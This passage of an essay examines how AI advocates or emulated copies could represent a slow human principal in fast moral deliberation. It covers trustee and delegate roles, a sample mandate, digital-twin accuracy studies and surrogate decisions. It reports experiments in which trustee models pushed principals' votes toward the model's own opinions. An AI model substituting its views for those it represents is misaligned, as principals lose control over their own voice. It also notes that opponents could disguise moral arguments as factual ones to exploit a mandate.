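The voters were simulated, so nobody could ask them whether the delegates had predicted them correctly or the trustees had served them well. All four models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. But greater ability may not fix the problem, since in both pairs the larger model shifted more on contested questions than the smaller one.

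It is also hard to tell how much of the shift was bias. The default question was about society and the trustee question was about one person, but the honest answers to both may often be the same. A state pension for everyone over 65 would help a poor person, for example. Voters earning under $50,000 also moved towards the defaults much more than those earning over $100,000. Some of what looks like the model's politics could therefore be a fair estimate of people's material interests, and the experiment can't separate the two without real voters.

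The trustee's instructions have a more serious problem for moral questions, because they defined a person's good mostly as benefit to that person in money, relationships, happiness and career. Another invented voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. Her delegate voted against the state pension because she believes in self-reliance. Her trustee scored the pension 85 and 90, and going without it 50 and 40, so it would vote yes at any value of α. Margaret's belief that the state shouldn't provide a pension seems to have counted for very little. A rule about experiments on animals would scarcely affect the principal's own welfare, so a trustee that scored it this way would have almost nothing to base its scores on except its own opinions.

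Wording also mattered here. Averaged over the four models, support for the statement that people should eat less meat for the sake of the environment rose from 65% among delegates to about 96% among trustees. Average support for the statement that people should be free to eat as much meat as they want without government pressure was a little over 60% in both roles. The two statements are compatible, but when a principal tells her advocate to do what is best, the result is likely to depend on who drafts the motion.

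The effect would also add up across a group. If 100 principals with varied opinions all appoint trustees that run on one model, nearly all the trustees may argue for the same view. On immigration, the delegates in this experiment would have split 59 to 41, and the trustees 92 to 8. Over a long enough session, a model's default views can also lead a delegate away from its principal's position, but they can affect a trustee from the start because its mandate is to use its own judgment. Fulay and colleagues suggest that any system acting as a trustee should at least make this explicit to the person it represents.

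### Objectives for the client, means for the lawyer

Lawyers combine the two roles. Under the American Bar Association's model rules of professional conduct, the client decides the objectives, and the lawyer consults the client about the means but has much more freedom in choosing them. A few decisions always belong to the client, including whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead and whether to testify. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes an AI political delegate for every citizen and compares using one to hiring a lawyer. The delegate would supply expertise, and its owner would decide how much freedom to give it and when to step in.

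Dividing objectives from means looks well suited to a slow principal with a fast advocate. A person's objectives change slowly, so she can set them in advance and review them in an hour a day. Decisions about means come up constantly, but the advocate can make most of them without her. The division also fits Rehfeld's scheme, since her judgment governs the objectives and the advocate's governs the means.

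Even in law, the line between objectives and means can be hard to draw. Robert McCoy, who was facing the death penalty in Louisiana, insisted that he had killed nobody. His lawyer thought the evidence overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was guilty, which he saw as a means to the objective of avoiding execution. In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the US Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that maintaining one's innocence is itself an objective and so for the client to decide.

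McCoy knew what he wanted before the trial began, and nothing in the trial was meant to change it. In a moral deliberation, the members argue about the objectives themselves. Suppose that the principal's objective is to prevent cruelty to animals. The members will soon ask whether insects count as animals, whether it is cruel to cause pain that the animal forgets at once, and whether cruelty matters in itself or only because of the suffering it causes. Each answer changes what her objective means. If the advocate must hold the objective fixed, Burke's complaint applies in full, because the most important question was settled before the discussion. But if the advocate may revise the objective whenever an argument persuades it, it has become a trustee over the part of her outlook that she most wanted to control.

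She might avoid this problem by giving the advocate a deeper objective, which is to find out what is right and treat her opinion about cruelty as a means to that. But any advocate could claim to be following this instruction, however it voted. She could instead ask it to reach the conclusion she would reach herself with more time and information, which makes an idealised version of her the trustee. That standard is more definite, but still very hard for her to check.

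A more modest repair keeps the division but draws it between actions rather than topics. The advocate may discuss anything, including the principal's deepest commitments. It may state the best case against them and explore what would follow if she gave them up. Mansbridge observes that negotiators need to be able to say some things without being held to account for them, because they have to show the other side that they understand its position. But the advocate may not vote or make agreements based on a changed commitment until the principal has heard the argument and accepted it. Diplomats have similar arrangements for reserved questions, which they may discuss but not settle.

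The lawyer's division still works in this form, but while the advocate waits for its principal, it may have to spend up to 96 subjective days voting for a view it already thinks is mistaken. Burke would have found that intolerable, though the delay may well be worth it for a principal who can't tell from outside whether the new argument is a discovery or a clever error.

### A specimen mandate

Suppose that the session is to decide whether scientists may carry out experiments that cause serious pain to animals, and on what conditions. The principal in the worked example might sign something like this:

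1. The advocate argues for what the principal believes is right for everyone affected, animals included. It does not trade her vote for advantages to her personally.
2. It starts from her present views. She is nearly certain that causing an animal serious pain needs a strong justification. She is fairly confident that saving many human lives can provide one, and that curiosity alone cannot.
3. On matters of fact, such as whether a computer model could replace an experiment, the advocate follows the best evidence, whatever she believed before.
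4. On how much animal pain matters, it may explore any argument and concede points for the sake of discussion. It may not vote against a view in clause 2 until she has heard the argument and agreed to the change.
5. It chooses its own allies, wording and order of argument, without deceiving anyone. It may propose or accept any rule that is consistent with clause 2.
6. If none of these clauses settles a vote, it votes as it expects she would after an hour's conversation with a good advocate on each side, and it records that this was a guess. If it cannot make a confident guess, it abstains.
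7. Each day it brings her no more than four questions and a report of no more than 7,000 words, beginning with whatever it has done that she is most likely to dislike.
8. The mandate ends with the session, or earlier if she withdraws it.

Clause 7 is based on how much fits in her hour. Four questions at five minutes each and half an hour of reading leave ten minutes to spare. Clause 6 specifies whether the advocate should report her first reaction or a considered one, which a strict delegate could not decide alone. An hour's conversation is an arbitrary benchmark, and another principal might choose a week of reading. A longer period brings in more of the advocate's own reasoning and makes it more of a trustee.

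The mandate is easiest to exploit when it is unclear whether clause 3 or clause 4 applies. Suppose the participants are discussing fish, and an opponent argues that a fish's reaction to injury isn't really pain, because pain requires brain structures that fish lack. Part of this dispute is about which inner states should be called pain, which comes close to asking which of them matter morally. But the argument sounds factual, and the advocate may change its position on matters of fact without asking its principal. An opponent who knew the terms of the mandate would therefore have a strong incentive to present moral arguments as scientific ones.

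The principal could require the advocate to treat every doubtful case as a moral question and bring it to her. At four questions a day, she can answer 120 in the whole session, or one for every 25 days of the advocate's time, so she would have to tell it which mistakes she minds most. Given her views, she would probably mind wrongly deciding that an animal feels no pain more than wrongly deciding that it does. She might therefore let the advocate extend protection to new animals without asking, but require it to ask before taking any protection away.

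## Teaching an AI advocate what its principal thinks

Under the specimen mandate, the advocate must vote as its principal would after an hour's conversation if no other clause settles the vote. To do that, the advocate needs to know far more about her than eight clauses can hold. She can answer a questionnaire, give an interview, correct a written profile or hand over her existing writing, and an engineer can use this material to retrain the model. Researchers have tried all of these methods, mostly to build digital twins, AI models that predict how a particular person would answer a question.

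### Five ways to teach it

Questionnaires cover the widest range of topics. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money and risk. The questions took each person about two hours over three sessions. A fourth session, of 24 minutes, repeated 88 of them to measure how consistent people's answers were. A language model uses a person's answers to predict how they would answer a new question.

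A questionnaire misses whatever its designers didn't think to ask, and multiple-choice answers leave out reasons. Someone who ticks "disagree" beside a statement in favour of animal experiments may object to the pain or may doubt that the experiments work. Models also have trouble picking out the relevant answers from a long list. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), selecting the relevant answers for each prediction raised a small model's exact matches from 57% to 62% in one round of data and from 56% to 63% in another.

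An interview lets the principal decide what is important. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on current issues, making up follow-up questions as it went. Even so, the transcripts contained the answer to only about one in ten of the survey questions the researchers used as a test, and gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. For the rest, the model had to rely on general knowledge about people.

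A small part of an interview seems to provide much of its benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the model's accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview might not work as well, though, because a random fifth of a two-hour interview touches on more subjects than its first 24 minutes.

For a single moral topic, the interview can be much narrower. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype that asks users what they believe, why, and how strongly. It asks for clarification where an answer is vague, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or amend. An interview like this would produce most of clause 2 of the specimen mandate, which records what the principal thinks and how confident she is.

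The third method is to keep such summaries in a written memory. Low and colleagues describe the Habermolt platform, where an agent interviews its user and selects what to record. The user can edit the text at any time, and an edit changes how the agent behaves in every discussion it joins. Checking a 5,000-word memory would take the principal 21 minutes at ordinary reading speed. She would probably notice a false statement about herself but could easily overlook an omission.

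Notes from an interview can be almost as accurate as the full transcript. Park and colleagues got 68.7% accuracy from bullet-point summaries and 69.4% from full transcripts. But a longer memory isn't necessarily better. On Habermolt, opinions written from memory were more alike than those from topic interviews, and agents with longer profiles wrote opinions slightly more like everyone else's. The correlation with profile length was only 0.15, though, and people with long profiles may simply be more alike.

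Past writing takes the principal almost no time to provide, since her emails and posts already exist, but it is the least reliable source. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their own text, and most predictions stayed close to the population average. GPT-4 did best, with limited success. Because most people are fairly average, such predictions can have a low average error even if the model has learned nothing about the individual. The principal may also never have written about animal pain.

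Fine-tuning trains the model further, which stores the information in its weights rather than in notes that it reads. It takes no more of the principal's time once the material exists, but one person's interview is very little to train on. Researchers therefore usually pool many people's data, which teaches the model which answers tend to go together. Fine-tuning gave Park and colleagues their best survey predictions, but in games played for money their fine-tuned models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. The principal also can't read the weights and correct a mistake, as she can with a written memory.

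A full questionnaire and a full interview would take four of her seven hours of preparation, and she still has to draft a mandate. She would probably do better to spend half an hour on her life in general, an hour or two on animals, and 20 minutes correcting the notes.

### The same result for different reasons

Comparing these methods requires a definition of a faithful advocate. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that it is too strict to require an advocate to say exactly what its principal would say, because many differences in wording don't affect the decision. They argue that this standard is also too lax, because small errors in each reply can build up over a long exchange.

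They judge a representative by results instead. It is faithful if the decision procedure yields the same outcome with it as with the person, or at least an equally good one on average for everybody involved. In simplified form:

gap = max | average payoff with the person − average payoff with the representative |

The payoff is how good an outcome is for a participant. The average is over the ways the process might turn out, and the maximum is over a chosen set of decision procedures and ways of scoring outcomes. A perfect representative has a gap of zero.

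Suppose three members, Ben, Clara and the principal, are voting on a painful experiment. Ben votes yes and Clara votes no. The principal would vote no because she thinks the pain is unjustified, so the experiment would lose two to one. Her advocate votes no in her place, but explains that the experiment costs too much. The result is the same, so the advocate is perfectly faithful by this definition even though it has misstated her reasons.

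If there is a round of discussion before the vote, Ben hears the complaint about cost and offers to halve the budget. The advocate believes that its principal cares about cost, so it switches to yes and the experiment passes, even though the principal would have voted no at any price. Whether wrong reasons matter therefore depends on which procedures the maximum includes. They can matter in a deliberation because other people respond to the reasons given.

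Judging an advocate by outcomes also gives little protection to a principal who is usually outvoted. If Clara had also voted yes, the advocate could have voted yes in the principal's name without changing the result.

How an advocate argues can matter as much as what it argues for. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 6,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities. The final budget was closer to a person's wishes if that person had told the agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state its preferences as numbers. Two advocates that know the same things about a principal could therefore get her different results.

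Taken literally, the definition would require a poor debater's advocate to lose the arguments that the debater would have lost. In a deliberation that moves much faster than the principal thinks, it would require even less of the advocate, because the principal herself could hardly affect the outcome. It is more useful to compare the advocate with a version of the principal who thinks as fast as the other participants, but nobody can observe that version to check.

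### Standing in for people who were there

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on records from the research behind the Habermas Machine, the AI mediator that drafts group statements. In that research, 2,290 people in the United Kingdom met in groups of three to five for 1,662 discussions of political questions, with the mediator's help.

The researchers fine-tuned language models on data from 1,828 participants to write participants' criticisms of the mediator's draft, then tested the models on the other 462. To represent someone, a model needed little more than that person's written opinion on the question. The researchers then replaced one or all of the real criticisms in a group with the models' versions and had the mediator revise its draft again.

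Participants rated statements revised using the fine-tuned models' criticisms about as highly as the originals, while criticisms from models without this training led to worse revisions. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one person worried that a severe tax would make rich people leave. The larger fine-tuned model produced the same objection, but the smaller one produced only agreement with the draft.

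But nobody went back to ask the participants how far they agreed, so the scores are another model's estimates. The models also wrote only the criticisms, after the participants had stated their own opinions. When a language model compared the revised statements directly, replacing a single criticism made little difference, whichever model had written the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues suggest this is because the mediator tends to ignore outlying criticisms. If so, the experiment was a weak test of how well an advocate would represent someone with unusual views.

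In a second experiment, Anthis and colleagues asked people how well an agent had represented them. The agent briefly interviewed each of 746 Americans and then spoke for them in a budget discussion. Participants generally agreed that it had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. That is encouraging, although people may judge a short discussion on an unfamiliar subject generously. The average participant's preferred budget also shifted by 13.9 percentage points between the surveys before and after this process. Some of that shift is ordinary inconsistency, but an advocate that had perfectly captured a participant's first answer would often have been wrong about the second.

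### What a score of 0.85 means

People's inconsistency is the reason for a measure called normalised accuracy. If someone answers the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer 80% of the time, it would be unfair to expect an agent to match 100% of the first set. So researchers divide the agent's score by the person's own:

normalised accuracy = 68% ÷ 80% = 0.85

The best-known result in this field comes from Park and colleagues. In the original version of their study, they gave GPT-4o each person's interview and asked it to predict that person's answers to 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. GPT-4o matched 69% of people's answers, and the people themselves repeated 81% of their answers when asked again.

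A score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the agent has captured 85% of a person. An agent that matches 51% of the answers of someone who repeats only 60% also scores 0.85. And an agent that knows nothing about anyone scores well above zero, because people agree about a lot. Park and colleagues revised their study in November 2026, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, for everything except the fine-tuning. The last column below measures how far each method gets from always guessing the most common answer to matching the person's own consistency:

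| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Questionnaire | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Questionnaire and interview | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Both, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

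A two-hour interview gets the model about halfway from a generic guess to the person's own answers. This gain is substantial, and it seems to reflect the individual. With both sources, the simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. With only demographics, it agreed more with the generic simulation than with the person.

But interviews and questionnaires did not make the simulations more accurate in the games, where participants played for real money and decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger. None of the simulations beat guessing that each participant would make the average choice. People's accounts of themselves predicted what they would say better than what they would do. Much of an advocate's work is speaking for its principal, but it also has to decide what she would give up.

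### Weak predictions of individuals

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much worse results when they tested twins on new tasks. They invited people who had answered Toubia and colleagues' 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. In all, 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that correlation, the twins' answers account for about 4% (0.20 squared) of the differences between people.

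Peng and colleagues also measured accuracy as one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. A twin that says 6 when the person says 5, on a scale from 1 to 7, scores 0.83. Random answers averaged 0.629, and a model that knew nothing about the person averaged 0.734. Adding 14 demographic facts raised this to 0.746, and adding all the person's other answers raised it to 0.748, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance. The extra answers also raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20, so they helped the model rank people against one another slightly better.

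Park and colleagues first reported higher correlations partly because they calculated them across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. Nearly everyone approves of feeding children and disapproves of theft, so a twin that always gives the typical answer can correlate strongly with almost anybody across questions. Across people it would score zero, because its answer to each question would be the same for everyone. A principal who wants an advocate to represent her particular views needs it to do well across people.

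The twins did worse than average on political topics and on questions with a socially desirable answer, both of which are common in moral deliberation. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than the best version of GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.23.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple table that predicts people's answers from their demographic group. None of the models beat the table on the General Social Survey. On the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their moral, religious and political values, they did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the table.

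These results are more compatible with the better ones than they seem. In the Park study, the researchers removed the exact questions they were predicting from the questionnaire, but many similar ones remained. Peng and colleagues asked about topics that the original 500 questions had barely covered. Twins seem to do well when a new question resembles the old ones, but an advocate will face many questions that don't.

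### Questions she has never considered

A smaller project tested this directly. *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes how researchers from MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about healthcare, public surveillance and housing. The best model inferred people's current beliefs correctly 78% of the time. When the researchers changed the circumstances and asked what people would think then, the best score was 69%. People matched their own answers 86% of the time after two weeks, and dividing 69% by 86% gives a normalised accuracy of 0.80.

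On healthcare, when GPT-4o predicted that someone would change position, it got the direction right 89% of the time, but it was right about whether they would change at all only 49% of the time. This matters for an advocate because the model could predict which way an argument would move someone, but not how strong the argument had to be to move them. Longer interviews didn't reliably help, and one model did slightly worse as the interviews went on.

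Clause 6 of the specimen mandate depends on this kind of prediction. Suppose the principal has never thought about insects, and another participant argues that farming them for food causes suffering on an enormous scale. The advocate can tell that the argument supports protecting insects, but it has to guess whether an hour's conversation would persuade her to vote for a ban.

A model's high score at predicting someone's survey answers is poor evidence that it would correctly guess their view on the moral standing of insects. Many survey questions are about the facts of people's lives, and a model can deduce, for example, that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Familiar political opinions also tend to go together, so someone's view on gun control is a clue to their view on taxes, but the moral standing of insects isn't part of any familiar set of opinions.

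There may also be no right answer to compare the guess with. If the principal's snap answers changed over a fortnight, normalised accuracy would divide the advocate's score by a low number, making even a poor match look good. And no survey has recorded the considered view that clause 6 requires.

Errors also add up over a long argument. If a conclusion depends on five judgments and the advocate gets each right 70% of the time, it gets all five right only 17% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Likewise, someone who repeats 80% of her own answers would repeat all five only 33% of the time. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the 0.85 result the strongest evidence on how closely an AI can match a particular person, but notes that it comes from comparing recorded answers, not from following anyone over time. The advocate in the worked example has to stay close to its principal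 for eight subjective years.

### How well relatives do

Human proxies aren't very accurate either. When a patient can't make decisions and hasn't left instructions, most American states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers test surrogates by describing a hypothetical illness to patients and surrogates separately and comparing their answers.

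In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time, as they report in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). This resembles the survey scores of AI agents only by coincidence, since guessing would get half of the yes-or-no treatment questions right but would match only about 27% of answers on the General Social Survey.

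Patients who chose their own surrogate got no more accurate predictions than those whose surrogate came from a standard list of next of kin. Talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. More recent work mostly agrees. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. Some of the studies it covers found that surrogates were more accurate after hearing the patient discuss treatment. But *I Wish I Knew*, from 2025, concludes that this kind of planning doesn't easily improve accuracy.

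Even these figures can overstate how accurate surrogates are. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* presented 200 patient-surrogate pairs with scenarios about strokes, and they agreed 76.5% of the time. In one scenario, agreement reached 96% because nearly every patient wanted a clot-dissolving drug and nearly every surrogate said so. Five patients would have refused the drug, and only one of their surrogates predicted it. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was no higher than 0.18 in any of the four scenarios.

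Surrogates seem to make mistakes partly because their own wishes influence their decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates tried to respect their partners' wishes but also brought in their own, and that differences in attitudes to risk could explain some of the errors. Surrogates also may not know when they are wrong. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research on African-American dialysis patients in which only 35% of patient-surrogate pairs agreed about the goals of care at the end of life, and the surrogates' confidence was barely related to whether they agreed. An advocate whose confidence was equally unreliable would misapply the instruction in clause 6 to abstain when it can't make a confident guess.

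Shalowitz and colleagues also compared surrogates with a crude rule based on national surveys, which used no information about the individual patient's wishes. The rule predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again, and would not want it otherwise. In the scenarios the rule covered, which were easier than most, it was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

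In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, the predictor would use large surveys to estimate an incapacitated patient's preferences from characteristics such as age, religion and education. Critics objected that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy, because it relies on what similar people want and ignores the patient's own reasons.

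In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with a personalised version (the P4), a language model fine-tuned on material from the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects this too and proposes a different AI tool. The P4's proposers defend it in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), but they still describe it as something to be built.

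The objection about reasons is more serious for an advocate than for a medical predictor. A hospital needs only a decision, so a correct guess based on the patient's age and religion would at least produce the right treatment. An advocate that guessed its principal's votes in the same way could not explain her reasons when another member asked for them.

The advocate does have a great advantage over a surrogate because its principal is awake and can give it an hour a day. The stroke study suggests that the advocate should use that hour to ask first about views that would be unusual for someone of her age, background and politics, since guesses are least reliable where she differs from people like her.

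## Using an emulated copy of the principal

An emulated copy of the principal would start with her memories, opinions and habits of reasoning, including the unusual views that an AI is most likely to get wrong. It would not need to interview her, so she could spend her seven preparatory hours on the mandate.

A copy would also reduce the guesswork in clause 6 of the specimen mandate. An AI has to predict how an hour's conversation would affect the principal's vote, whereas a copy can have the conversation, which takes 36 seconds of calendar time at 100 times human speed. The copy can then explain the vote, because its reasons would be hers. It would be no cleverer than she is, so a copy of Pitkin's Jones would be as bad with numbers as Jones, though it would have more time to check the sums.

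### No one can make one yet

No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest complete brain map so far, which covers the 166,000 neurons of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. A human brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

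A wiring map is also only a first step towards an emulation. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model, built from a fly's wiring, that steers a simulated body towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. The company says the model largely lacks internal states such as hunger and the ability to learn, which an advocate would need to be useful in a debate.

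Current mapping methods also require a dead brain, which technicians chemically fix and cut into slices tens of nanometres thick. A living principal would need a scan that left her unharmed, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that non-invasive methods such as functional MRI can't pick out single neurons. If only destructive scanning worked, it would leave no slow principal to represent. Bostrom and Shulman think a person could survive as an emulation, in which case the principal could join the fast debate herself.

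The phrase "digital twin" can make emulated copies of people sound nearer than they are. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) explains that this will be an AI model trained on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, so it will not be a copy of anyone. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a brain does, from an emulation, which does so through the same internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it had no memory of it. By that standard, the AI advocates researchers have built so far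 are simulations.

The remaining arguments for and against copies assume that someone can copy the principal accurately without hurting her.

### Eight years apart

The copy matches the principal only at the moment of copying. In the worked example, it then lives 8.2 subjective years among people she never meets, while one month passes for her.

Adults change a fair amount over that sort of span. In one American survey, 3,808 adults took the same personality test twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.52. It would have been 1 if everyone had scored the same both times. Some of the difference is noise, since people answer differently even after two weeks.

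In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) used that survey to check a larger claim, that people underestimate how much they will change. They asked 7,519 people aged 18 to 68 to complete a short personality test as they were at the time. Half then completed it as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to ten years later. To compare the same decade of life, they set the predictions of 30-year-olds, for example, against the recollections of 40-year-olds. Across the age range, people remembered more change than those ten years younger expected. A second study, of 2,717 people, found the same for ten basic values such as success and security. That gap was smaller among older people but persisted after 50.

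The correlation between people's present and remembered personalities was 0.51, almost the same as the measured 0.52, so they don't seem to have exaggerated how much they had changed. The correlation between present and predicted personalities was 0.65, which suggests that people predicted too little change. The comparison is rougher than it looks, because the two groups took different tests, and describing two versions of yourself in one sitting avoids the noise that comes from being tested on separate occasions. Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the claim would be easier to believe with data on actual change instead of memories.

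Later work had such data for life satisfaction, but researchers disagreed about what it showed. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of the American survey and found that most people either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, concluded from the same data that people systematically expect too little change. Busseri and Harris (2020) stood by their original finding. The dispute is partly about whether to judge by averages or by individuals.

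The illusion may not be universal either. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants recalled more change in their values over the past ten years than they expected over the next ten, but Chinese participants recalled about as much change as they expected. Some people who expect little change may also be right. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, young adults thought they had become more open to experience over the past decade but did not expect to become more so, which is roughly how that trait develops.

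The evidence that people change is therefore better than the evidence that they fail to predict it. It is also better for personality than for values, because on values these studies rely on what people remember and expect. None of the studies followed people through eight years of full-time moral argument. Most adults have a job, a family and neighbours who expect them to stay the same person. The copy would have left all of that behind, so it would probably change more than the survey's participants did, though a copy of a 60-year-old might well change less than a copy of a 25-year-old.

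If the illusion is real, the copy will have it too. At the start, it could sincerely promise to stay true to the principal's views and be as wrong about itself as she would be about herself.

### When the copy comes back disagreeing

Suppose the copy comes back from the session convinced that an animal's pain doesn't matter if the animal forgets it at once. The principal finds this view appalling, and one of them has to yield before she casts her vote.

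Idealising subjectivism, a popular view in metaethics, seems to favour the copy's judgement over the principal's. It holds that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after a suitable process of improvement, such as learning more, imagining other lives more vividly, thinking for longer and clearing up contradictions. The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values even if no moral facts exist apart from anyone's attitudes. For example, someone who is indifferent to fish only because he believes they feel nothing may be making a mistake by his own standards. The copy has thought about the question for eight years longer than the principal, so it looks closer to her idealised self, and her disgust may be what people feel before they have thought the matter through.

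This works only if the eight years improved the copy. Brainwashing and head injuries also change people's values, and eight years among opponents who want her vote could have had some of the same effect. So a defender of the view has to say which processes count as improvements, which is hard. We can test a method of arithmetic by checking whether it gets the right answers, but we can't test these processes that way, because the right answer here is by definition whatever the right process produces.

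Giving the copy full information wouldn't settle how to weigh an animal's pain against a human life, and two copies that learned the same facts in a different order might reach very different conclusions. The principal could instead pick the reflection process she now thinks best, but she may have no settled opinion about that, and it is unclear why her opinions about how to reflect should overrule her opinions about animals. Asking the copy whether the process was good doesn't help, since a brainwashed copy would also praise the process that produced it. Reflection also has no natural stopping point, because even if eight years are better than none, 80 years might reverse the conclusion reached after eight.

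The sceptical conclusion is that improved versions of a person are only advisers. The principal could send out ten copies, let each reflect for centuries and listen to what they report. If they disagreed, she would still have to choose which to heed, and if they agreed, she could still reject their advice. Her choice would partly create her values, because no complete set existed beforehand for the copies to discover.

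Idealisers have two decent replies. One is that such a choice looks arbitrary, since there is nothing for it to get right. The other is that the copies might agree on a great deal. Even if they split over forgotten pain, all ten might reject hurting animals for fun, and a principal who was tempted to allow it would then have good reason to think she was making a mistake. (Someone who believes in objective moral truth can avoid the dispute and treat the copy as a colleague who has studied the question for eight years and may still be wrong.)

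Under clause 4 of the mandate, the copy can't vote on its new view until the principal agrees, and idealisers and sceptics understand this rule differently. Idealisers think it guards against a bad process, so the principal should ask whom the copy listened to, what it read and what it was offered. If that history looks sound, she should give way, however odd the conclusion feels. Sceptics think she may refuse even when the history is sound and she can find no fault in the argument.

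A principal who can't decide between these views could defer to the copy more readily on claims she is less confident about. She was only fairly confident that curiosity never justifies a painful experiment, so she has less to lose by deferring on that. But she was nearly certain that serious pain needs a strong justification, and if she defers on that, she risks giving up something she cares about to a process she barely understands.

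Agreement among ten copies of the principal is also weaker evidence than agreement among ten different people, because the copies share her blind spots. Bostrom and Shulman warn that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it to find psychological weaknesses, then exploit them in every other copy. An opponent who stole the principal's saved copy could test arguments on it until one worked, and that argument would probably also work on her advocate and perhaps on her.

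### One long life or many short ones

She could limit the change by never letting a copy run for long. Hanson calls a copy made for a brief task a "spur". The principal would save the copy's state on the first morning, run it for a subjective week, say, then end it and start another from the same saved state. At a speed ratio of 100, covering the whole session would take:

| Length of each run (subjective) | Calendar time per run | Copies needed in turn |
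|---|---|---|
| One hour | 36 seconds | 72,000 |
| One week | 1 hour 41 minutes | 429 |
| One year | 3.7 days | 9 |
| Whole session | 30 days | 1 |

A week-old copy has had little time to change, but also little time to learn. The participants produce about 1.5 million words in a subjective week. At ordinary reading speed, a new copy would need 106 hours to read what was said during its predecessor's week. That is more than six days at 16 hours a day, which would leave almost no time to speak. The new copy would therefore have to rely on its predecessor's notes, and any slant in them would pass from copy to copy.

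Other members might also tire of an ally who needs reminding every week of what it promised them. And a copy that runs for only a week could not appreciate an argument that takes a month to appreciate. The length of the run therefore determines much of what the mandate was meant to determine. A copy that runs for an hour is close to a delegate that gives the principal's view after a short discussion, while one that runs for eight years is likely to become a trustee, regardless of its instructions.

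Combining the two approaches might work better than using either alone. One copy could run for the whole session and do the arguing, while fresh copies judged any change in its views. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something similar as a safeguard when people modify digital minds, with an earlier saved state reviewing the effects and approving or vetoing the change. A fresh copy could listen to the veteran's case about forgotten pain for a subjective week and report to the principal in under two hours. Each fresh copy would need to start from the original saved state, because if each year's copy only had to satisfy the previous year's, a series of small, reasonable steps could lead to a position that the first copy would have rejected.

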